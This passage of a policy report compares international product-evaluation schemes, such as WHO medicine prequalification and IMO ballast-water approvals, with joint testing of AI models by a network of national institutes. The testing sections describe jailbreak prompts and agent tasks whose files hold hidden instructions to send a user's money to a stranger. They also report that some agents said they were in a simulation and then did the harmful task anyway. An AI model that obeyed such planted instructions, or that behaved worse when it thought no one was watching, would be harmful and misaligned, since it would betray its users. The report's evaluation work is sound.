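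The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO. A panel ruled against Europe in 1997, partly because the ban did not conform to the Codex standards. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reasoning. It held that governments must base their measures on international standards but need not copy them, and may choose a higher level of protection if they have a proper risk assessment.

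Europe lost anyway because the law required it to base the ban on such a risk assessment, and it had not done so for any of the six hormones. It had relied partly on IARC's work, which showed that the hormones could cause cancer but did not examine the residues in meat.

Europe kept the ban, and in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against European trade worth $116.8 million a year. A 2009 settlement opened the European market to more hormone-free beef. The Codex standard therefore made the ban expensive but could not end it. WTO enforcement has also been weaker since the Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019, because a government that loses a case can now often block the ruling by appealing.

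In a later ruling in the same dispute, in 2008, the Appellate Body found that a WTO panel had treated Europe unfairly by consulting two scientists, including Alan Boobis, who had taken part in JECFA's own assessments of the hormones. It criticised the panel's choice, not the scientists' conduct. An AI programme likewise could not expect a court to accept its evaluators as neutral witnesses about their own results.

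No WTO agreement names a source of standards for AI safety. The agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, but it covers goods, and it is unclear whether that includes a model that customers use over the internet. An AI programme's standards would probably be voluntary for governments at first, as Codex standards were for the first three decades.

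### What would carry over to AI

The division between scientists and delegates could carry over to AI safety almost unchanged. The disputes over glyphosate and hormones show that governments will fight over the consequences of the experts' findings, but the findings remain on the record. Codex's practice of publishing a summary and withholding the underlying data could also work, if the summary left out working methods of attack.

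The acceptable daily intake (ADI) has no obvious counterpart in AI safety. Toxicologists can set an ADI by dividing the no-effect dose by 100 because they have decades of experience with how harm rises with dose and how much sensitivity varies. Nobody knows what the equivalent no-effect level would be for a model's skill at hacking, or whether a model with a tenth of that skill would be ten times safer. An AI programme could still set thresholds for concern, but it would have to present them as judgements and expect to revise them often.

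A chemical also stays the same, so one evaluation can serve every country for years. The glyphosate molecule that JMPR assessed in 2016 was identical to the one Monsanto sold in 1974. An AI company can retrain a model or change its safeguards, and connecting the model to new tools may give it abilities it lacked when experts examined it. Evaluators would have to name the version they tested and specify which changes would require a new evaluation.

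AI evaluators would need to do more than read the developer's dossier, because AI has no established equivalent of good laboratory practice, and a developer's own tests may miss what an outsider would try. However, a second team can often repeat a test of an AI model within days if the company gives it access, whereas toxicologists need another two years to repeat a two-year rat study.

The largest difference between pesticide makers and AI companies is what they gain by cooperating. A pesticide maker supplies data because a Codex limit helps farmers export crops treated with its product. If nobody supports a pesticide when it is due for review, the Commission can revoke its limits even where there is no known danger to health. In 2025 delegates asked the Commission to revoke all the limits for five such pesticides. An AI company can sell access to its model in most of the world without any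 comparable limit, so governments would have to offer it another reason to take part, for instance by buying only models that the programme has evaluated.

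## What happens when a joint scheme inspects factories or judges machines?

Drug makers let foreign inspectors into their factories because a place on WHO's list of approved medicines helps them sell to UN agencies. Makers of ballast-water equipment disclose their chemistry to a UN expert group because a treaty requires approval for any system that treats the water with active chemicals. No international body approves nuclear reactors, so the national regulators who license them have shared their reviews. Reviewers in all these schemes judge a finished product or design, and some also visit its makers, which the food-chemical committees do not do.

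### WHO's list of approved medicines

In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered to sell HIV medicines to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient a year, when the brand-name versions cost around $10,000 or more in rich countries. UN agencies wanted to buy cheap copies, known as generics, but many countries that needed them had no regulator able to check their quality. That year WHO began to "prequalify" medicines, examining each product and adding those that pass to a public list for buyers. According to GaBI Online's *WHO prequalification programme for medicines*, WHO launched the programme in partnership with UNAIDS, UNICEF and UNFPA, with support from the World Bank. WHO traces prequalification back to 1987, when it began to vet vaccines for UNICEF.

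WHO alone judges the medicines, so prequalification is less of a joint programme than Codex. The other agencies matter mainly because they buy the medicines.

WHO prequalification follows a broadly similar procedure for medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests, as Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification* explains. For a medicine, WHO and other UN agencies first publish an invitation that names the treatments they want. A manufacturer then submits a dossier on its version. For a generic, the dossier usually has to include a bioequivalence study, in which a few dozen healthy volunteers take the copy and the original on separate occasions. Researchers measure the drug in the volunteers' blood to see whether both versions deliver the same amount at the same speed. If they do, the manufacturer does not have to repeat the large trials that showed the original works.

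Many of the assessors who read these dossiers work for national regulators, which lend them to WHO for sessions in Copenhagen, where UNICEF has its supply centre. WHO also borrows inspectors for factory visits. A WHO staff member normally leads the visit with an inspector from an experienced national authority, and the host country's regulator can observe. The inspectors check whether the production lines and raw records, such as weighing logs and printouts from laboratory instruments, match the dossier.

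According to GaBI Online, the inspectors began visiting makers of active ingredients in 2003 and, in 2004, the clinics and contract laboratories that run bioequivalence studies. After a medicine is listed, WHO can inspect again and have samples tested. According to WHO's *Overview*, it also vets quality-control laboratories and lists those that pass, so that agencies and governments know where to send samples.

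WHO has no legal power to enter a factory in India or anywhere else. A medicine maker consents to inspection when it applies for prequalification, and if it refuses, its product is not listed. This works because a maker left off the list can lose large sales. International agencies spend billions of dollars a year on medicines for poorer countries. WHO's *Prequalification of medicines saves lives* (2012) names UNICEF, UNFPA, Unitaid (an agency that pays for new treatments) and the Global Fund among the organisations through which millions of patients get medicines. For its main diseases, the Global Fund generally requires a medicine to have either WHO prequalification or approval from a strict national regulator, though it allows temporary exceptions.

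By July 2012 WHO had prequalified more than 280 products. This shows that manufacturers found the list worth joining, but it is little help in estimating how many poor-quality medicines the programme kept out.

The list's influence depends on buyers choosing to rely on it, and they can stop. In 2004 the United States was starting a very large AIDS programme of its own, and it required approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead of relying on WHO's list. The FDA set up a fast review for generics, which gave manufacturers another way into much of the same market. WHO adapted by accepting the American reviews as a basis for its own listings.

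### How long it takes, and what it costs

WHO has aimed to spend no more than about nine months of its own time on a full assessment. This excludes the time the maker spends answering questions or fixing faults the inspectors found, so the whole process has often taken well over a year. A medicine that a strict national regulator has already approved gets a much shorter review.

For its first 12 years, the medicines programme charged manufacturers nothing and depended on donors, chiefly Unitaid and the Gates Foundation. WHO introduced a fee in 2013. Since 2017 it has charged a five-figure dollar fee for a full assessment and an annual fee for staying on the list. Manufacturers must pay the assessment fee whatever WHO decides. The fee is small compared with a Global Fund order, but it can deter a company that makes a little-used medicine with low profits. Donors still pay for much of the work.

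Many governments can use the same review. Since 2012 WHO has shared its assessment and inspection reports in confidence with participating national regulators, if the medicine's maker agrees. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to allow the medicine in its country, and aims to do so within 90 days. With these reports, a small authority in, say, Malawi does not have to send its own team to inspect a factory in Hyderabad.

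### When WHO took medicines off the list

In 2004 WHO inspectors examined contract laboratories in India that had run bioequivalence studies for makers of HIV generics. They found work that did not meet international standards, so WHO could no longer rely on the results. In May it removed two Cipla medicines from the list, and in August three made by Ranbaxy, another Indian company. Ranbaxy then reviewed its other studies, found discrepancies in the records, and in November withdrew all its remaining HIV medicines from the list.

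WHO advised patients already taking these medicines not to stop treatment if they had no alternative, because untreated HIV was a greater danger than a generic drug of uncertain quality. Cipla's medicines returned to the list within months, after new studies. Ranbaxy's problems were much more serious. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to US regulators, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

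WHO inspectors later found plainer signs of fraud at Semler, a contract research company in Bangalore, where a spreadsheet described how to manipulate volunteers' blood samples to give a study the desired result. In 2016 WHO told manufacturers to stop submitting studies from Semler and to repeat elsewhere those they had already used.

Assessors who only read the dossiers would probably have missed both problems, because an invented result can look just like a real one on paper. This is the best argument for a right to see raw records. The 2004 case also counts against the programme, because WHO listed the medicines and agencies bought them before anyone checked the laboratories. WHO corrected this, but nobody can know how many other false studies its inspectors missed.

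### The chemicals in ballast water

Ships carry ballast water to stay stable when they have little cargo. They take it in at one port and release it at another, along with whatever lives in it. Zebra mussels probably reached North America's Great Lakes this way in the 1980s, and later clogged water pipes. In 2004 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a convention that requires ships to manage their ballast water. Some treatment systems filter the water and expose it to ultraviolet light. Others kill organisms with "active substances" such as ozone or chlorine, which could themselves poison a harbour, so the convention requires IMO approval for every system that uses them.

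According to the *List of ballast water management systems that make use of Active Substances* (2026), IMO's environment committee agreed in July 2005 to create a technical group under GESAMP, the panel of marine scientists that ten international organisations now sponsor. The scientists review each system and advise the committee, where governments decide.

A maker must take its dossier to a government that belongs to IMO, and that government checks the application and submits it. The maker can use a government other than its own. Denmark has proposed a system made by COSCO, a Chinese company, and the United Kingdom and Liberia have each proposed one from South Korea. A maker could therefore look for a lenient sponsor, but every application goes to the same group of scientists.

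The maker has to disclose which chemicals the system uses or produces, how much of each remains in the water at discharge, and how toxic they are. IMO keeps the original test reports confidential, but not information on safety and the environment, so the group can explain in its published reports what a system releases and why the experts approved it.

Linders (2013), in *The Methodology to Evaluate BWMS for Risks to the Environment*, described the group's methods when he was its chair. For each chemical, the experts estimate the concentration that ships would cause in a harbour, known as the predicted environmental concentration (PEC). They compare it with the predicted no-effect concentration (PNEC), below which they expect no harm to algae, crustaceans or fish. Suppose a by-product would reach 2 micrograms per litre, and its no-effect level is 10:

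PEC ÷ PNEC = 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2

A ratio below 1 suggests that the chemical is safe at that concentration. A higher ratio means that more evidence or a change to the system is needed.

Cold water complicates the estimate because chemicals break down more slowly in it. The experts adjust for this with a formula:

half-life at temperature T = half-life at 20 °C × e^(−0.095 × (T − 20))

The half-life is therefore about 2.6 times as long at 10 °C. A chemical that loses half its strength in one day in warm water would take more than two and a half days at 10 °C, and a ship might discharge it before then.

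The group also considers the treatment's effects on the crew, port inspectors, swimmers and people who eat seafood, and whether it will corrode the ship. Many systems make chlorine from seawater and so produce the same by-products. In 2013 the group was adding 25 chemicals to a shared database so that applicants could use existing data on them.

### Two approvals, and then a third

A system first needs Basic Approval, which is based on published data and laboratory tests. The maker then builds a working version and tests the treated water, usually at a site on land. At this stage the experts prefer results from the treated water to figures from the literature, because a mixture of chemicals may be more harmful than any one of them alone. If the experts are satisfied, the committee can grant Final Approval.

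The wait between Basic Approval and Final Approval has varied. PureBallast, an early system from Sweden, received both on the same day in July 2007. COSCO's system received Basic Approval in April 2025 and Final Approval in May 2026.

By June 2026 IMO had granted 65 Basic and 55 Final Approvals. Its list omits refusals, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it. The difference of ten is not the number of systems that failed, because some makers may have dropped their projects or still be working on them, and some newer versions, such as Hyundai's HiBallast NF, appear only among the Final Approvals.

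South Korea and Japan proposed 28 of the 55 systems with Final Approval. In 2013 both countries also had scientists in the group, alongside members from Britain, Canada, Nigeria, Portugal, Sweden and the United States. The list contains no evidence of favouritism, but a country with a large industry is likely to have many of the relevant experts.

IMO charges applicants a fee to recover the cost of the group's review, and the experts do not begin until it is paid. The fee covers the evaluation and does not guarantee approval. This arrangement works better when a scheme has many applicants. IMO granted 55 of its Basic Approvals by May 2015 and only ten in the following 11 years. With so few applicants, each must pay more towards the group's fixed costs, or someone else must make up the difference.

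After Final Approval, a maker still needs a national authority to grant the model "type approval" before selling it for use on ships. The GESAMP experts judge whether the treated water is safe to release, and the national authority tests whether the treatment kills enough organisms. IMO's list records a type approval for 43 of the 55 systems. The other 12 may have failed, or their makers may not have finished the tests or may have lost interest.

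### Why type approval became stricter

Under the convention, discharged water must contain fewer than ten living organisms at least 50 micrometres across per cubic metre. The early guidelines for testing this gave national authorities a lot of discretion. Test sites differed in their water and methods, and a system that performed well at one could work poorly on a ship with muddier or colder water.

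Shipowners worried that if a port inspector found that an approved treatment system did not work, they would face a penalty and have to buy a replacement, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Serious problems remain ballast water says industry*. Shipping associations cited this risk when they advised governments not to ratify the convention until IMO changed the rules. They had a commercial interest in delay, since treatment systems are expensive, but the complaint was fair.

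IMO commissioned a study to compare testing practices and collect data on how systems performed after installation, Maritime Professional reported. It adopted stricter guidelines in October 2016 and turned them into a mandatory code in 2018. Makers must now test in fresh, brackish and salt water, examine the effects of temperature, declare the conditions in which a system will not work, and report failed tests. Systems installed on ships after late October 2020 must meet the newer rules.

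Ships that already had older systems could generally keep them, because governments did not want to punish owners who had bought early. Manufacturers that wanted to keep selling their systems had to have them tested again. BalClor, a Chinese system, first received type approval from China in 2011 and then from Norway in 2018. Other systems on IMO's list also have a second approval or an amendment from about that time, probably for the same reason.

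The GESAMP experts had not made a mistake, since judging whether the systems worked was never their job. But a buyer who saw "Final Approval" from a UN agency could easily have assumed that someone had checked this. A programme that tests only one kind of risk should choose a less sweeping name for its approvals.

In 2013 the scientists were also considering asking for more toxicity tests, but Linders thought these would not be feasible until the convention took effect, which happened only in September 2017. Until then, makers applied because they expected the law to create a market, and a much more demanding review might have deterred some of them.

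### Regulators who shared their reactor reviews

In 2005 nuclear regulators in the United States, France and Finland were all working on the EPR, a new European reactor design. They decided to help one another, and in 2006 their cooperation became the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP). By 2017 it had 16 national regulators, including those of China and Russia, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Phase 1 Summary Report 2006-2021*. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, provides the secretariat, and the International Atomic Energy Agency takes part.

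MDEP is more a network of national authorities than a joint programme of international organisations. Vendors apply to each country's regulator for approval and pay any fees it charges. MDEP itself does not approve reactors or charge vendors. The US regulator, for instance, bills applicants by the hour, so its income depends on how long the review takes rather than whether it approves the design.

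Regulators reviewing the same design met in a working group, where they compared the questions they had put to the vendor, shared draft findings and explained how they had resolved difficulties. They also inspected suppliers together. One regulator led the visit under its own rules, others took an active part, and each could use the findings that applied under its own law. This meant a factory did not need several visits about the same component.

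Recognising "first-plant-only" tests was another way to save work. These tests examine a feature of the design, such as how a new cooling system behaves, rather than the quality of one plant. The regulators agreed on guidance for operators who wanted to rely on a test from the first reactor of a type instead of repeating it at every later one.

When the members of a group agreed on a technical question, they could publish a common position. By 2021 they had produced 39, including 13 on digital control systems, as well as 43 technical reports. The positions have no legal force, but agreement among regulators is hard for a vendor to ignore. In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the EPR's safety systems were not independent enough of its everyday controls, and its designers made changes.

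Each country in the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) kept its licensing power. The American, British and Chinese regulators all accepted the AP1000, an American design, but each judged it under its own regulations. MDEP's benefit is hard to measure because nobody knows how long those reviews would have taken without it. *Praise for work of new nuclear reactors international forum* (2021), from the British nuclear regulator ONR, credits the programme with supporting four of Britain's design assessments, but ONR was a member, so this is not an independent evaluation.

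### What the reactor regulators could not share

Reactor vendors compete with one another and their designs contain valuable secrets, so they worried that many regulators could open MDEP's shared electronic library. MDEP protected the library with a password, limited access to participating regulators, and restricted some areas to members of a single working group. If a regulator outside the programme asks for another country's proprietary information, the secretariat must get that country's permission or refer the regulator to that country.

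Even with these protections, members still had different rules on sharing information, and a document might need an export licence before it could leave the country. The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends taking account of export licences and commercial issues, but gives no example of a safety review that suffered because of them. It does report that some regulators could be reluctant to provide sensitive documents. Regulators could also be less frank with one another when company representatives were present, but the groups needed those companies to explain their designs.

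The agency says that "other regulatory work of higher priority" was by far the biggest impediment to taking part in MDEP, so secrecy was not the main practical problem. Regulators had lent their experts to the programme but could still call on their time.

The programme still exists but is much smaller. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Annual Report Covering Activities from July 2024 to June 2025* (2026) lists six members: Argentina, China, Hungary, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. All three founders have left. Much of the decline was planned, because the groups on the EPR and two other designs had finished their work by 2021. But Finland and Britain had intended to stay for the next phase. Finland's Russian-designed reactor project collapsed in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Britain left the group on a Chinese design later that year, after completing its own assessment.

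The Nuclear Energy Agency provides MDEP's secretariat. China does not belong to the agency and Russia is suspended from it, but regulators from both countries take part in MDEP, and a Russian official has chaired its board. A technical programme can therefore include states outside its host organisation. It is less clear whether such a programme can keep rival powers together, since the United States left when it no longer needed the group for the designs it was reviewing.

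### The conditions that recur

Five conditions appear in these schemes in some form, though not always under the control of the international body.

| Condition | Medicines | Ballast-water systems | Reactor designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to submit | Sales to international buyers | IMO approval required by treaty | National licence |
| Right to inspect | WHO, with the maker's consent | National authorities oversee tests; the GESAMP group reads dossiers | National regulators, sometimes together |
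| Borrowed expertise | Assessors and inspectors from national regulators | Scientists from several countries | Regulators' own staff |
| Fee independent of the verdict | Assessment fee, plus an annual fee for listed products | Fee to recover the cost of review | Charges by some national regulators, none by MDEP |
| Power to withdraw approval | WHO | IMO and national authorities | National regulators only |

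Three schemes that lasted cannot show that every condition is necessary, and a better test would include schemes that failed. But the table suggests that the conditions depend on one another. For example, WHO has the right to inspect only because makers have a reason to submit. If the Global Fund began buying medicines without checking the list, some makers would stop consenting to inspections, and WHO could not compel them.

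Purchasing and law provide that reason in different ways. A buyer can act quickly and alone, but it only influences companies that want its business. A treaty can cover every ship trading between its member countries, but the ballast-water convention took 13 years to come into force.

Borrowing experts can build trust as well as supply labour. A regulator in Ghana, for example, has reason to trust a WHO inspection if its own staff have worked with the inspectors and know their methods. But employers can recall the experts they lend, as MDEP's members found. A scheme that borrows all its experts therefore cannot control its timetable, which is presumably one reason WHO also employs permanent staff.

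Annual fees make the rule about fees harder to follow. A charge for each assessment gives the evaluator no direct reason to approve a product, but WHO loses an annual fee if it removes a product from its list. The sum is too small to explain any WHO decision, but a programme that got most of its money from such fees would have a reason to keep doubtful products listed. It could avoid this by charging every applicant the annual fee for a fixed number of years, whether or not the product passed.

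Withdrawing approval also has to be easy enough that somebody will do it. IMO's *Procedure for approval of ballast water management systems* allows withdrawal, for instance if test records turn out to differ materially from the data behind the approval. IMO's 2026 list records no withdrawals, which may mean that the systems are safe or that nobody checks them closely once they are at sea. WHO has withdrawn approval several times, partly because its inspectors keep returning to factories and laboratories and so have new evidence to act on. It is also easier for WHO to remove a medicine from a list than for a government to order a shipowner to remove a machine that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

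## Have existing bodies already tested AI systems together?

ITU and WHO spent five years building a shared system for testing medical AI, and a network of national institutes has published three joint tests of general-purpose models. The testers learned a lot about testing methods. As far as the published reports show, none of this work involved a frontier model before its release.

### Medical AI at ITU and WHO

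WHO and ITU agreed on the project in July 2018, and their Focus Group on AI for Health first met that September in Geneva, according to ITU. WHO contributed its knowledge of health care, and ITU its knowledge of technical standards. They wanted to write guidelines for evaluating medical AI and build a platform where outsiders could measure how well a product worked. A focus group is a temporary ITU forum open to people outside ITU's membership, and participants normally cover their own expenses. It can produce drafts and recommendations, but it can't approve products.

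Doctors and developers formed topic groups, each for one medical use, such as reading X-rays or identifying venomous snakes. ITU eventually counted 24 groups, three of which were just starting. One covered apps that ask patients about their symptoms and suggest possible causes, and was led by Ada, which makes such an app. Nine companies took part in that group, according to Ada's *Introducing AI4H*, so competitors were designing the test for their own products.

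Secret test data would have limited the advantage this gave them. If developers could see the cases beforehand, they could train a system on the answers, and it might score well without being any better at diagnosing a new patient. Wenzel (2019) presented a plan in which each topic group would collect data that no developer had seen, specify its format and agree on a scoring method. Developers would then submit their AI systems to run on the focus group's computers. Each system would process one case at a time, and the platform would compare its answers with the correct ones. ITU says developers would receive their results, which would also appear on a leaderboard, possibly without names.

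The symptom group's first benchmark was much simpler. According to Ada's *Progress towards an MVP to globally benchmark AI symptom assessments*, the group's medical experts chose several diseases and linked them to symptoms, and the group then used test data and test AI models. This was a sensible way to find faults in the platform, but it couldn't show whether any company's app was safe.

Nine topic groups, including those on malaria, radiology and skin disease, appear to have taken part in the trial audits that followed. FG-AI4H described the audits as a way to train the groups and to produce methods and reports for a medical journal. The focus group does not seem to have published the total number of systems assessed, or scores for named commercial products. ITU's list of outputs for 2023 includes specifications for training and testing, guidance on clinical evaluation and descriptions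 of the topics. The focus group is therefore a good precedent for writing test methods jointly but a weak one for judging products.

Wenzel expected the work to take from 2018 to 2020, but it lasted until 2023. The pandemic interrupted it, though getting the data was probably a bigger obstacle. Every topic needed patient records that developers had never seen, with diagnoses that doctors agreed on. Privacy laws make it hard for hospitals to send such records abroad. Companies also had little to gain from a score, because no large buyer relied on this platform the way buyers rely on WHO's list of medicines.

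In July 2023 ITU and WHO replaced the focus group with a Global Initiative on AI for Health, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, joined them. The initiative has concentrated on guidance and on helping governments adopt medical AI. In 2025, for example, the three agencies published a brief on AI in traditional medicine. The initiative has no known programme for testing commercial products.

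### A network of national institutes

Most joint testing of general-purpose models has taken place in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network isn't a joint programme of international organisations, because it joins national bodies and a European one. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as planned areas of work. It makes a cautious commitment to testing, which "may include" joint exercises and the sharing of national results "as appropriate".

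In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. Britain took over as coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute has changed names twice since the launch, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), said the institute would use the network to promote American interests as well as good measurement science.

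### One model, three scores

The first joint exercise was a pilot in October and November 2024. Teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta had released that July. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so the teams did not need Meta's cooperation.

The teams used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. One consisted of school maths problems. Another, SQuAD 2.0, contained questions about short passages, including some that the passages did not answer, to test whether the model would make up an answer. The teams knew these tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to find out whether three institutes could get the same result.

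At first they could not. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (per cent correct) | 96.2, after a first result of 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths scores had a technical cause. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and found differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

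The gap in reading came from choices about how to question the model. An F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the right answer is "20 July 1969" and the model writes "July 1969", its precision is 1 and its recall is two-thirds, so it scores 0.8. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. The model scored more than nine points higher in the American team's test than in the British team's.

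None of the three reading scores is wrong, but they could lead to different decisions. If the threshold were 80, the model would be above it on the American score but below it on the British one. For a dangerous ability such as hacking, the higher score would usually be more useful, because a determined attacker would also try to get the model's best performance. A joint programme would have to specify how hard its testers should try, as well as which questions they should ask.

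The American team also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba, but the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise followed that advice. It was published on 10 February 2025, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Singapore led the exercise. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), lists every member except the United States as a participant.

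The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts or checked machine translations of them. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether small differences in computing set-up affected the results. The institutes used a third AI model to classify each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the classifications.

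On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half the jailbreaking prompts. However, the models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages.

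The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often rated answers too favourably because they included a warning. When a prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need. The AI judge accepted the answer, but the human reviewer thought it helped the user violate someone's privacy.

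Literal translation caused other problems. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but it had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was acceptable. A joint programme would need experts who know a country's law as well as its language.

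The results are rough, because they come from a single run in each language and most languages had few reviewers. Vij and colleagues also did not reveal which model got which score. They describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This fits Gemma 2 but is far too small for the open-weight version of Mistral Large, so another institute repeating the exercise could not be sure which version to download.

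### Agents with access to email and bank accounts

In July 2025 the network published its third and largest exercise, which tested AI agents. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

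To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were left out. The agents could use simulated tools, such as an email account or a banking service. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group contained a trap, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent was asked to post.

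The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent, well below the figures for conversation in the second exercise. These pass rates reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use the tools. Around 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English ended in such a failure. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight points either way if the tasks were a random sample, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

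Canada's institute found a case where a model seemed safer because it was less capable. The smaller model leaked less information in Farsi than in English. After reading through what it had done, the reviewers concluded that it was no more cautious in Farsi but was worse at using the tools it needed to carry out the harmful instructions. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as the models got better at the language.

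In this exercise the AI judges were less reliable. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. They were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the reviewers in Mandarin. Some agents also said that they were in a simulation and then carried out the harmful task, so it is hard to know whether they would have done the same with a real bank account.

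The reported results differed even on the shared English baseline. The Canadian chapter gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent, while the French chapter gives 60 per cent. The two teams may have treated unclassifiable answers differently. The gap is small, but a company whose model fell just short of a threshold would question it.

### Hacking tests and their broken parts

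The hacking tests used two other models, both openly released. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. In each of 119 puzzles, the models had to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. The testers gave them ten attempts at each puzzle, then changed one setting at a time to see its effect.

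Most changes made little difference. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes, and removing one of its tools had no significant effect. The choice of puzzle set mattered most, since both models did far better on the easier set.

The number of attempts also matters, because results varied from one attempt to the next. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a puzzle each time, independently of earlier attempts. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

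1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

One evaluator could therefore report a success rate of 20 per cent and another 89 per cent for the same model on the same puzzle. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

Some of the puzzles were faulty. One gave the wrong name for a file the model had to open ("encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py"), which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Another required the model to download a file, but the model could not reach the internet from its test environment. An automated search found signs of faults like these in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The search could have flagged harmless messages, and a better model might have found a way round the faults. But faulty tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, so evaluators need to read the records of the attempts as well as the scores.

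The report contains a mistake of this kind. In the detailed analysis, a higher "temperature" setting, which makes a model's output more random, reduced Model E's success rate but hardly affected Model F's. The summary of the findings swaps the two models. Readers can't easily notice such a slip when the models are anonymous.

### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the members' roles in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Some other members, including Australia, France and South Korea, ran their own tests. There is no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of the exercises.

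Kenya's role grew over the exercises. In the second, its staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers, and in the third they also wrote ten fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, has no institute in the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring.

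Adan and colleagues worked mainly from published documents, which do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada is a rich country, so money alone probably does not explain the division of labour. This division was efficient because the ten institutes did not each have to build the same system, but a member that can't run a test can't check the leader's result. A joint programme could give every member access to the same testing platform and let a second institute repeat important tests.

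### Guidance instead of a fourth exercise

As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later published exercise. That year the network turned to written guidance instead. Its members met in Seoul in July and completed their first best-practice document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses several lessons from the exercises. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure before they start and check a sample of automated scores against human judgement. They should also score every model the same way, but they may adapt their instructions to each model if they want to measure the most it can do. These practices would have made the reason for the gap between the American and British reading scores clear from the start, though they would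 not have eliminated it.

The guidance deals mainly with existing tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out other parts of a frontier evaluator's work, including attacking safeguards, testing agents, studying whether a model helps a person do something dangerous, and interpreting test results. The members plan to work on agents next.

### Standards and company reports

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI standards since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The committee has agreed on common terms and published standards on risk management and on measuring how well some AI systems perform.

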